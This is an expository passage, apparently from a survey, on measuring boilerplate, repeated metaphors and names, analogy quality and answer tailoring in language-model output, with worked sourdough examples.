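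A gap also puts a lower bound on how many abstracts a model wrote or edited, which Kobak and colleagues estimated at 13.5% for 2024. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, explain why the true share is probably much higher. Let $\beta$ be the share of papers written with a model's help, and $m$ the share of those papers that contain the word. Then $o = (1-\beta)h + \beta m$, and since $m$ cannot exceed 1,

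$$\beta = \frac{o-h}{m-h} \ge \frac{o-h}{1-h}$$

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The gap is 17 points, but the new bound is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. Searching for any word from a large group brings $m$ closer to 1, which tightens the bound. Using such groups, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers that month showed signs of a model's help.

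The estimate assumes that human vocabulary has stayed on its old trend. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" are entering spontaneous speech, and some writers now avoid them. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites a critique that vocabulary changes are not a calibrated measure of model use. Still, Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 publisher's survey in which more than 70% of respondents said they used models to help with writing, so an estimate in this range is believable.

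An evaluator can't learn much about a single text from these counts. A third of abstracts would contain "these" even if no model had helped write them, and Kobak and colleagues say that their method cannot identify individual abstracts. But the counts are a practical reason to take a human baseline from before 2023, since a model may have helped write much of the later text.

### Overused phrases that do no harm

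Even when models clearly overuse a phrase, most uses of it are fine. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* counts "rather than" in papers on language processing and finds about one use per 1,000 words in 2026, seven times the 2019 rate. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses without knowing which year each came from. One found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying and the other 8.3%, and they seldom picked the same ones (kappa was 0.18).

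A program that flagged every "rather than" would therefore be wrong about nine times in ten, by either reader's standard. But the average 2026 paper contains the phrase eight times, and the researchers estimate that about half of the papers contain at least one use that would annoy a given reader. Phrase counts are more useful for judging a long text, or many answers together, than for deciding whether one sentence is bad.

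Looser patterns are harder to count. A search for "X, not Y" also picked up unrelated commas, so only 38% of its matches in the 2019 papers were real contrasts, compared with 94% in 2026. After correcting for these false matches, the apparent fourfold rise in the pattern becomes tenfold.

Lists of phrases also go out of date. When GPT-4o wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of 2019 papers, it used "rather than" no more often than the original papers did. GPT-6-sol used it about 18 times as often as the originals, but a list built from GPT-4o's papers would not have included the phrase.

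Developers can stop a model from using the phrases on a list. Paech and colleagues wrote a program that scans the text as the model generates it. When a listed phrase appears, the program goes back to its first token, makes that token less likely and samples again. A softer setting still allows "tapestry" in an essay about tapestries. They also trained gemma-3-12b, a Google model, on the corrections, which removed 83–92% of the listed phrases and barely changed a model judge's score for writing quality. That score covered things like spelling, coherence and repetition, so it doesn't show that the stories became less generic. The model may also replace a banned name with another stock name.

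### Sentence templates

A model can also repeat a sentence pattern with different words each time. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) find such patterns by labelling each word with its part of speech and searching the labels instead of the words. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. A sequence that recurs often enough in a collection of texts is a syntactic template. The researchers looked for templates of four to eight labels and generally kept the 100 most common.

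In one study, nine models summarised film reviews. On average, 95% of their summaries contained at least one six-label template, compared with 38% of the human texts. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the human figure is an average of the published summaries (46%) and the reviews themselves (29%), and because a longer text has more chances to contain a template. GPT-4o's summaries contained about as many templates per word as the human summaries (0.041 and 0.040), though Llama 3 70B's contained nearly four times as many.

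The human baseline matters here as well. In reviews of medical evidence, which follow a set form, 88% of the models' texts contained a template, but so did 83% of human texts. An evaluator who saw only the models' figure might blame the models for a convention of the genre.

About 97% of OLMo's film summaries contained a template, regardless of how random the word choice was. Most templates are ordinary English. Three quarters of OLMo's templates were among the 50,000 most common six-label sequences in a sample of its training data, compared with 34% of the other sequences in its text.

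Matching part-of-speech labels can also uncover copies with altered details. Given the start of a training passage about industrial rents, OLMo continued it almost word for word but changed a rent of $5.94 per square foot to $13.92. The share of test passages counted as memorised was 5.3% with exact matching and 6.4% with part-of-speech matching.

### Self-repetition and compression

Other measures give one score for a whole set of outputs. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares several of them on news summaries. The self-repetition score for an output $d$ is

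$$SRS(d) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} N_i\Big)$$

where $k$ is the number of 4-grams in $d$ and $N_i$ is the number of other outputs that contain the $i$-th one. If one 4-gram recurs in five other answers, another recurs in two and the rest are unique, the score is log 8. The evaluator then averages the scores.

Compression is a quicker way to find repetition. The program gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier ones, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is the size of all the outputs joined into one file, divided by the size of that file after compression. An evaluator can also compress the words' part-of-speech labels to measure repeated sentence patterns. This version separated human from model summaries best, with a ratio of 5.33 for the human summaries and 5.46 to 5.94 for those of the six models. A measure based on embeddings showed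 no difference between the human and model summaries.

The paper recommends reporting self-repetition, Self-BLEU (the average n-gram overlap between pairs of outputs) and both compression ratios. It also recommends reporting length, because most of these measures make short texts look more varied. Measures that compare every pair are slow, and the paper estimates that they would take 48 to 800 hours for a set of about 50,000 instructions. Gzip is fast but only finds repeats within the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,500 words, so it can miss a phrase that recurs every few hundred answers, and shuffling the answers can change the ratio.

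Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, in *Clustering by Compression*, use compression to compare two texts, $x$ and $y$. Their normalized compression distance is

$$\text{NCD} = \frac{c_{\text{joined}} - c_{\text{small}}}{c_{\text{large}}}$$

where $c_{\text{joined}}$ is the compressed length of the two texts joined together, and $c_{\text{small}}$ and $c_{\text{large}}$ are the smaller and larger of their separate compressed lengths. If $y$ repeats $x$, then compressing both takes hardly more space than compressing one, and the distance is near 0. If they have nothing in common, it is near 1. In theory, each $c$ should be the length of the shortest program that could produce the text. As *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) explains, nobody can compute that, so a real compressor has to stand in for it.

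On short texts, a real compressor is a poor substitute. Gzip adds at least 18 bytes to every file. Suppose two unrelated comments each compress to 80 bytes plus those 18. The joined file takes 178 bytes, so the distance is (178 − 98)/98, or 0.82. If each comment compressed to 8,000 bytes plus the 18, the distance would be 0.998. Shared words lower the distance very little, because a pointer takes up nearly as much space as the short word it replaces.

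Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, met this problem on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the median comment was 22 tokens long. The compression distance between a comment and a post was nearly the same whether or not the comment was relevant, so they measured relevance by word overlap instead. But they still used compression distance to compare each agent's comments with one another. They concluded that the 67.5% of agents whose average distance was at least 0.8 varied what they wrote. By the arithmetic above, completely unrelated comments could fall on either side of 0.8, depending on their length. The 3.6% of agents that averaged below 0.5 are better evidence, and probably did reuse a template.

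### The methods on answers A and B

Neither A nor B contains any of the stock phrases from Antislop's fiction lists. A list built from baking advice would probably flag A for "keep an eye on" and "with practice you". It might also flag B if the human baseline were general English, because few people write "overproofed" outside baking and the word would look heavily overused.

It is better to count phrases across answers to many different questions. In a collection of answers only about collapsed loaves, "the dough has overproofed" would recur in many of the best ones and could be mistaken for a stock phrase. With more varied questions, B's diagnosis would appear only where it applied, while A's phrases would still recur throughout the collection.

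Part-of-speech templates help even less, because the labels discard the details that make B useful. "Try four hours" and "try forty hours" have the same parts of speech, and so do "the dough has overproofed" and "the team has won". Both answers are under 200 characters, which is too short for compression distance to be useful.

Rewording the two answers can reverse which one a phrase list flags. An invented version of B reads: "Nine hours is too long at 27 °C. Start checking at four, and go by the fingertip dent rather than the clock." A list containing "rather than" would flag it, although the baker needs to know that contrast. An invented version of A reads: "Loaves slump for as many causes as there are kitchens. Befriend your flour, court the clock and let each bake tutor the next." This version would pass, but it doesn't tell the baker what to change.

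## Repeated examples, analogies and names

Two explanations of a collapsed loaf can share no phrases and still both compare the dough to an overfilled balloon. A phrase list would miss that repetition, just as it missed the reworded version of answer A. To find repeated ideas, an evaluator collects many answers to the same request, extracts the same kind of unit from each, and counts how often each unit occurs. The unit could be a character's name, a story's setting, an explanation's example, or a metaphor's vehicle (the thing it compares its topic to). Before counting, the evaluator merges units that differ only in wording, such as "a balloon" and "a party balloon". People or language models can do this by reading the answers, and programs can do it by clustering embeddings.

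Some researchers skip the extraction and compare embeddings of whole answers. That is quicker, but the scores are hard to interpret, and researchers still disagree about what the best-known ones mean.

### Metaphors about time

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" and collected 50 answers from each. They plotted embeddings of all the answers in two dimensions and found two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

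They also gave models 100 open-ended requests from real chats. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers by two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself" when asked for a motto for a self-help page.

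*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) checked the two clusters by having a language model label the vehicle of each metaphor. It used 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 models, a different set from the 25 in the plot. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%, so the answers had one dominant vehicle and a long list of rare ones. A two-dimensional plot can hide this pattern because it discards much of the variation between embeddings; in Schaeffer and colleagues' own data, two dimensions kept only 25–41% of it. Jiang and colleagues now describe the clusters more cautiously, as prominent regions of the plot. The correction hardly makes the models look more original, since nine answers in ten used the same vehicle.

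The rare vehicles can also make a collection look more varied than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues gathered another 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and computed the effective number of vehicles,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of vehicle $i$ among all the vehicles mentioned. Three equally common vehicles give 3, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. The 750 answers scored 6.2. But 132 of them, mostly from five models, offered a menu of several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, the effective number was only 1.9. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it is a poor guide to metaphors in general.

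Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is that Jiang and colleagues used too low a reference point for their similarity scores. That reference point was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Answers to the same request will nearly always score higher, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20–32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but an evaluator who treats a score of 0.75 as proof of a repeated idea will often be wrong.

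Neither study has a human baseline, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 models with volunteers' answers to the same 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, taken from an existing dataset. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, because no volunteer answered the same prompt 50 times. On that comparison, the models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque.

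The models' answers were also about four times as long as people's. Cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between one model's repeated answers and people's answers, but Davey and colleagues don't report this check for answers from different models. They also found that low similarity can be a bad sign. Some of the smallest models looked varied in Japanese and Basque because their text was incoherent.

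Analogies seem to be repetitive too. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) had ten models write ten analogies for each of a large set of sentences and stories. A language model then identified the field each analogy drew on and grouped the similar ones. Even when the prompt asked for creative and diverse analogies, the ten answers typically fell into about two groups. Grok-4.5 had the most groups, averaging 3.5. People who checked a tenth of the data agreed with the grouping 95% of the time, so the counts are probably sound, though again there is no human baseline. Asking for diversity also tended to lower the analogies' quality scores.

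Schaeffer and colleagues had similarly mixed results when they asked for unusual metaphors. Their best prompts reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 34% of classifiable answers. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

### Names and the Slop Ratio

Names are easier to count than ideas. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measure their repetition with the Slop Ratio, the chance that two characters drawn at random from a set of stories share a name. If the set has $N$ named characters and $c_i$ of them have name $i$, then

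$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose five of ten characters are named Elara, three Hemlock, one Ruth and one Omar. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one character and then another. Both are named Elara in 5 × 4 = 20 of these draws, and both are named Hemlock in 3 × 2 = 6. Ruth and Omar each appear only once, so they form no matching pairs. The Slop Ratio is therefore (20 + 6)/90, or about 0.29.

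The sum can be split into known and emergent names. A name is known if at least 2% of a model's characters had it before anyone tried to change the model's habits, and emergent otherwise. If Elara is a known name and Hemlock isn't, the known part of the ratio is 20/90 and the emergent part is 6/90. The split shows whether a remedy has removed the repetition or moved it to other names.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested several remedies on 20 models, which wrote 44,782 stories in four languages. The table gives the average chance of a shared name and the proportion of names in the English stories that appear in US records of real first names.

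| Remedy | Shared known name | Shared emergent name | Real first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban the model's 20 most common names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Have a reviewer track names and request changes | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Speculative naming, strict version | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

When the researchers banned the models' usual names, the models began repeating new ones. Gemma 3 27B used Hemlock 44 times. A version of Gemma trained with Paech and colleagues' method, which already discouraged stock phrases, switched to Fitzwilliam. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters, but when given a list of forbidden names, it used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times.

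On average, the ban reduced the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 1.6%, so the paper overstates its results when it concludes that such lists merely displace the repetition. A better objection is that the ban made the names strange. In German stories, the share of real first names fell from 43% to 9%.

In speculative naming, the model writes the story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each. A program keeps a running count of the names used and, in the strict version, picks the most probable set in which every name is still rare. Most of the benefit comes from the blanks and multiple proposals, which reduced the Slop Ratio by 89% even without the running count.

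The strict version's advantage over the reviewer depends partly on how names are counted. The study treats Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names, and speculative naming produced many more two-part names than the other methods. When the researchers compared only the first part of each name, the chance of a match was 1.0% with speculative naming and 1.1% with the reviewer.

Someone who reads one story about Elara may not notice the repetition, because they cannot know how many others there are. The fault is in the stories as a group, so it matters most to people who see a lot of the output, such as teachers and magazine editors. Three people compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. A majority had a preference in eight pairs, and in six of those they found the names from strict speculative naming more natural than the usual ones, but eight pairs are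 too few to mean much.

### Where stock names and vehicles come from

Researchers have looked for the source of this repetition in the base model and in the examples that developers use to turn it into an assistant. Training on these examples is called fine-tuning.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples. Thirty were metaphors that taught the format "[topic] is a [vehicle]", but none concerned the five test topics. The model still favoured one vehicle for four of those topics, which suggests that it had learned these preferences earlier, from ordinary text.

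The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with one extra metaphor per topic. If the extra metaphor used the model's favourite vehicle, that vehicle's share rose to 48–92%, depending on the topic. If it used the sixth most common vehicle, the share reached only 1–12%. An unlikely vehicle had almost no effect. After training on "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", the model still compared time to a river.

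Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their results support this only for single examples, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to introduce it. Developers also use far more data than this experiment did.

The researchers also found favourite metaphors in base models with no fine-tuning. With a plain prompt, Llama's metaphors for time varied, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's reply might, Llama used a river in 87% of its answers. OLMo 3 used a thief in 85% of its answers, and Qwen3 did so in 76%.

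In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) studied a pattern that ordinary text does not explain as easily. They collected 20,000 stories from four assistants, using prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51% and "Elias" in 26.5%. The name Elias was about 900 times as common in the stories as in a collection of recent novels, and the name Elara hardly appeared in the novels at all.

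Hamilton and Mimno searched the post-training data of OLMo 3, the data developers use after the base model is complete. They found 78,958 stories, of which 3,053 (less than 4%) contained at least one of the 11 words. Since the list includes "baker" and "mayor", many of those 3,053 stories may have nothing to do with lighthouses. Elias was 46 times as common in the assistants' stories as in the post-training ones. Mozo Quesada and colleagues overstate the finding when they cite this study as having traced the pattern to the 3,053 stories.

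Hamilton and Mimno therefore say that frequency in the training data cannot explain the pattern, and leave the cause open. The words appeared in 3% of stories in the first stage of post-training and 8–11% in the later stages. Many of the other stories involved copyrighted characters or adult content, so the researchers suspect training steers models towards the safer stories. Retraining OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories would be a direct test, but they did not do this.

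Both findings could be right. Rivers may come mostly from ordinary text and Elias mostly from post-training, or post-training may amplify a slight preference for Elias that the base model already had. Hamilton and Mimno tested only finished assistants, so their results can't show which explanation is correct.

It is inaccurate to call the repetition copying in either case. "Time is a river" appears in so many texts that no single author could claim it. The lighthouse stories have fewer possible sources, but a new story can share a name and a setting with some of those sources without reusing their text or plot. An evaluator would need to find a long verbatim match, or a close match in plot with a particular story, before accusing the model of copying, and would otherwise classify the repeated material as boilerplate.

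### Comparing one answer with many others

*GENIE* (2026) introduces a measure that compares a story with a population of other stories on six features: characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style. This comparison could reveal that a story about Hemlock has the same plot as one about Elara, which counting names would miss.

For each writing prompt, a language model generates questions, such as where the story takes place, and assigns each question to a feature. A model then answers the questions for every story. The novelty of story $d$ on question $q$ is its average dissimilarity from the population $P$:

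$$G(d,q) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big(1-\text{sim}(a_d,a_p)\big)$$

Here $a_d$ and $a_p$ are the answers to the question for the two stories, and a model judge rates their similarity. A feature's score is the average over its questions.

The same arithmetic would work for the baker example. Suppose eight of the ten explanations in the population compare the dough to a balloon. If matching comparisons have a similarity of 1 and all others 0, a new explanation that uses a balloon scores 0.2, and one that uses a tent, which none of the ten mention, scores 1.

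To test the measure, the researchers changed one feature of a story at a time, and separately paraphrased the stories without changing their content. A good measure of ideas should change after the edits but not after the paraphrases. The table shows the average change in three measures, in standard deviations. The Creativity Index is Lu and colleagues' measure of uncopied wording.

| Measure | New plot | New setting | Paraphrase |
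|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Embedding distance | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Creativity Index | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.29 |

Embedding distance changed twice as much when a story had new wording as when it had a new plot, so an evaluator checking whether two stories share a plot should ask about the plot directly.

GENIE's scores depend on the population a story is compared with, which here was 3,404 stories by 21 models. A high score means a story is unusual for a language model, although a human editor might have seen the idea many times. The story must also be similar in kind to those in the population. One method for increasing variety appeared to work well, but its stories averaged 98 words while those in the population averaged 488, so the comparison wasn't fair.

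Nonsense can score well, as it can with n-gram novelty, so the researchers filtered out incoherent stories. A coherent story can also become more novel without getting better. For example, one edit retold a story in the collective voice of some canned goods.

### Judging a single analogy

A new analogy can still be bad. Suppose a model adds this to answer B: "Proofing is like blowing up a balloon. The yeast keeps adding gas, and the gluten stretches until it is too thin to hold." An evaluator can ask whether gas and gluten relate to each other as air and rubber do, whether the analogy explains this baker's problem, whether a balloon is a common choice of comparison, and whether the analogy suits the reader.

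Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory requires each part of the topic to correspond to exactly one part of the vehicle, as *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) explains. The parts don't have to look alike, but the relations between them should carry over. *Teaching Through Analogies* (Barakat and Kochmar, 2026) gives the example of an atom and the solar system, in which the nucleus corresponds to the sun, electrons to planets and energy levels to orbital distances.

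Listing the parts this way makes errors easier to find. *ANVIL* (2026) is a system that prepares analogies and videos for lecturers. Its model judge lists the properties of a concept and assesses how well the analogy covers them and whether the correspondences are misleading. It might assess the balloon analogy as follows.

| Dough | Balloon | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast gives off gas | Someone blows in air | Sound |
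| Gluten stretches and traps the gas | Rubber stretches and traps the air | Sound |
| Warmth speeds up the yeast | No counterpart | Missing |
| Overproofed dough sags | An overfilled balloon bursts | Misleading |

This baker most needs the missing property, because without it the analogy explains why dough can overproof but not why nine hours was too long at 27 °C. Adding "and in a warm kitchen, someone is blowing hard" would fix that. Comparing baking to gardening because both take patience would explain even less, since the comparison would fit almost any question about bread.

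Evaluators can determine whether a vehicle is common by counting, as with the river. How much it matters depends on the task. A common vehicle is a problem in a poem that calls time a river, but not in a physics lesson that uses the solar system, because a student needs a familiar vehicle and will probably hear only one explanation.

In research, an analogy to something unusual may be more useful. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) uses a model judge to score how novel an analogy is and how far apart its two fields are. People shown two analogies agreed with the judge about novelty 76% of the time and about distance 89%. Each pair had one analogy from the top quarter of the judge's scores and one from the bottom quarter, so agreement would probably be lower for analogies with closer scores.

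Language model judges may be more reliable when they rank analogies than when they score them. Barakat and Kochmar had seven graduate students assess 45 pairings of a concept with a vehicle. The students rated each pairing from 1 to 3 for coherence, soundness of the mapping and explanatory power, and ranked the three candidates for each concept by how useful they would be to a learner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the students' rankings better than their exact scores.

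Models can be very good at short analogies. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), people rated models' completions of "A is to B as C is to D" analogies higher on average than those written by other people. Explaining a scientific concept by analogy is harder because several parts have to correspond at once.

### Analogies in the classroom

In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write three analogies for each of ten concepts from Chinese high-school textbooks. Only 16 of the 30 were correct. Errors in the others included misrepresenting the concept, relying on objects that behaved impossibly, and giving one object two roles. Adding rules against these errors to the prompt did not change the number of correct analogies. When GPT-4o picked the best of the three for each concept, six of its ten choices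 were correct.

The researchers then tested students on four concepts. Of the 44 students whose papers counted, half had only the textbook explanation and half also had an analogy. The analogies improved accuracy in biology (p = 0.042) but had no clear effect in physics. Shao and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the longer textbook explanations in biology. But both biology analogies were correct, while one of the two physics analogies was wrong and the other required students to imagine something that doesn't exist, so the quality of the analogies may explain the result as well as the subject does. The biology result is also only just significant, and the researchers ran many tests.

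Students given analogies were more confident in both subjects, whether or not they did better. On one question about the immune system, they were 27 percentage points less accurate than the other group. The analogy left out which cells recognise an invader, and two students said in interviews that they didn't return to the textbook once an answer seemed clear. An evaluator should therefore test whether readers understand the concept better, because asking whether they liked the analogy could mislead.

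The two teachers in the study preferred analogies that covered only part of a concept. The physics teacher thought that dominoes worked well for a nuclear chain reaction, but that the conversion of mass into energy had no everyday counterpart. This preference complicates any score that rewards complete coverage, because an analogy can omit a property if the surrounding text explains it and the reader knows where the comparison stops. Both teachers also thought many of the analogies were unnecessary, because a picture or a plain explanation would be enough.

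For an example, the evaluator first checks that it is really an instance of the point. A loaf that stayed flat because the yeast was dead is not an example of overproofing, even if it looks like an overproofed loaf. The example should also make the relevant feature easy to see. Dough left overnight in a hot kitchen is a good example of overproofing because the long time and the warmth are both obvious.

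### When answers should be the same

Jain and colleagues distinguished tasks by what should vary between answers. *Generation space size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea more precise by comparing the set of correct answers to a prompt with the set of answers a model might give. The generation space size is the number of answers in a set that differ in meaning. A model's output has collapsed if it gives only a few answers when many would be correct, as with metaphors about time. If only one answer is correct but the model gives several different ones, some of them must be wrong. A model that answers "Paris" all 50 times it is asked for the capital of France therefore has the right generation space size.

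It's impossible to count every valid answer to an open-ended prompt, such as a request for a poem about the moon, so Yu and colleagues built 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one clearly allows more answers than the other, such as "Name a land animal" and "What is the fastest land animal?" They checked whether various measures gave the broader prompt a higher score. The best were versions of EigenScore, which rises as the embeddings of a model's answers spread out in more directions. For each of the five small models they tested, the best measure ordered 60–75% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too unreliable for deciding whether a particular set of answers is too uniform, so a person still has to judge how much variety the question allows.

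A wide spread of answers can also mean that the question is unclear. One version of EigenScore was higher on average for ambiguous prompts in all five models. If the baker had written only "My sourdough collapses", several diagnoses would be reasonable, and the best reply might be to ask how long the dough had proofed and at what temperature.

The baker did give those details, so good answers should agree on the diagnosis and roughly on the timing, but their analogies could vary. If 90 answers out of 100 mentioned a balloon, an evaluator could fairly call the balloon boilerplate, though it wouldn't harm an individual baker. A developer who responded by making the model vary everything would get more varied analogies, but probably also some wrong diagnoses.

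## Testing whether an answer fits only its own question

A model can vary its wording, names and analogies and still give answers that would suit almost any question. Evaluators can check for this with the swap test. They score how well an answer matches its own question, then subtract its average match with other questions. A difference near zero means the answer fits its own question no better than the others.

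### Matching by words and by meaning

Shekkizhar and Earle used two versions of the swap test on comments from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The simpler version compares content words, which are the words left after a program removes common ones such as "the" and "should". The match between a comment $c$ and a post $p$ is their Jaccard similarity, the number of content words they share divided by the number that appear in either:

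$$J(c,p) = \frac{|W(c)\cap W(p)|}{|W(c)\cup W(p)|}$$

Here $W$ is the set of content words in a text. The swap score is

$$J(c,p) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} J(c,p_r)$$

where $p_1$ to $p_R$ are other posts chosen at random. The paper calls this score specificity, although it measures tailoring.

The baker's question has eight content words: sourdough, collapses, proofing, nine, hours, 27, °C and change. Answer B has 15, including nine, hours, 27 and °C, so it shares four of the 19 words that appear in either text. Answer A has 16 and shares only "sourdough", because "collapse" and "collapses" count as different words. For the swap, the other questions could be "Why is my sourdough so dense?", "How long should I bake a sponge cake?" and "What keeps a pie crust from going soggy?"

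| Answer | Match with own question | Average match with the others | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/23 = 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 4/19 = 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| E | 0/24 = 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

B does far better than A, as it should. But E, the sound advice copied from a baking page, comes last because none of its words match the baker's. It uses "sinks" and "proof" where the baker wrote "collapses" and "proofing".

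The other version avoids this problem by comparing embeddings. If $S(c,p)$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the comment and the post, the score is

$$S(c,p) - \frac{S(c,p_1) + \dots + S(c,p_R)}{R}$$

E would probably do much better on this version, since it is close in meaning to a question about collapsed dough. A would gain too, because it is also about sourdough.

Subtracting the average matters because a raw similarity score can be high even when an answer was written for a different question. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five small models answer 11,528 questions from the AskReddit forum and compared each answer with people's replies. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens, gave an average similarity of 85–87%. When the researchers compared the replies with answers to different questions, it still gave 84%. The cosine similarity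 of whole texts distinguished the two cases much better, falling from about 29% for matching questions to 5% for different ones. Both comparisons used the same set of answers, so the answers' length and style cannot explain the drop.

### Comments on Moltbook

The Moltbook study covers 800,730 posts and about 3.5 million comments from three weeks in early 2026. Shekkizhar and Earle sampled about 50,000 comment-post pairs and compared each comment with its own post and with ten random posts. They found that 65% of the comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their own post, and 56% of the sample shared no content words with it.

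The 65% figure probably overstates how many comments were generic. Some, like answer E, addressed the post in different words. Embeddings showed a meaningful match for 29% of the comments that shared no words with their post. That leaves about 40% of the sample generic by both measures, or up to 49% if the comments that shared only non-distinguishing words with their post were all generic too. Either figure is high for a site whose only purpose is discussion.

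To check the scores, Shekkizhar and Earle had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how specifically 2,000 of the comments addressed their posts. Its ratings correlated at 0.56 with word overlap and 0.59 with the embedding version of the swap score. Comments with high word-based swap scores averaged 3.29 out of 5, compared with 1.38 for those that scored zero. A random sample would probably give weaker correlations, because the researchers deliberately included 500 comments with high scores and 500 with negative scores. They also had no human ratings. The swap score therefore seems good enough for comparing large groups of comments, but not for judging individual ones.

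Very short comments are especially hard to score. "Agreed, this is exactly right" has few content words, and those are unlikely to appear in the post even if the agent read it carefully.

Most of the agents varied their comments from post to post. The 67.5% figure from compression distance is rough, but it fits the examples in the paper. Under a post complaining that most roadmaps never name a constraint, one agent wrote that it was contemplating "the nature of digital existence". An agent could write a new sentence like this under every post without responding to any of them. A check for boilerplate would flag few of these comments, but a swap test would show that they could go under any post.

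The site's format may partly explain this. Only 5% of comments were replies to another agent's comment, and 27% of those replies shared no content words with the comment they answered. Developers train assistants to take turns in a conversation, so the agents may find it easier to write a direct reply than a comment addressed to a group. But Shekkizhar and Earle caution that the agents that reply to others may be more capable.

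### Feedback shuffled between research papers

Feedback on a research paper is a harder case for the swap test, because some criticisms apply to nearly every paper. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, had GPT-4 comment on 3,096 papers from *Nature* journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They then compared its criticisms with those of the human reviewers. GPT-4 also did the comparing, by listing the separate criticisms in each review and deciding which ones matched. Their measure was the hit rate,

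$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}$$

where $A$ is the set of GPT-4's criticisms and $B$ is the set from one human reviewer. If GPT-4 makes six criticisms and the reviewer made two of them as well, the hit rate is a third.

For the swap, the researchers compared the human reviews of each paper with GPT-4's feedback on a different paper. They chose the different paper from the same journal and broad field for *Nature* papers, and from the same year's conference for ICLR papers.

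| Comparison | *Nature* journals | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human reviewer, same paper | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| Two human reviewers, same paper | 28.58% | 35.25% |
| GPT-4 and a human reviewer, different papers | 0.43% | 3.91% |

GPT-4 was therefore not giving every author the same list of complaints. The low rates for different papers also suggest that the matching was reliable, since overly loose matching would have found shared criticisms in unrelated reviews.

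It is less clear that the criticisms themselves were tailored to each paper. "Test the enzyme in more species" and "test the algorithm on more datasets" are nearly the same request, but a matcher could reasonably count them as different because the subjects differ. A model could then pass the test by adding each paper's subject to a stock criticism. GPT-4 did make some comments more often than human reviewers. It asked ICLR authors for experiments on more datasets about twice as often, and mentioned the implications of the research seven times as often. The ICLR papers were closer to one another in subject, and their hit rate after the swap was a tenth of its original value, compared with little more than a hundredth for the *Nature* papers.

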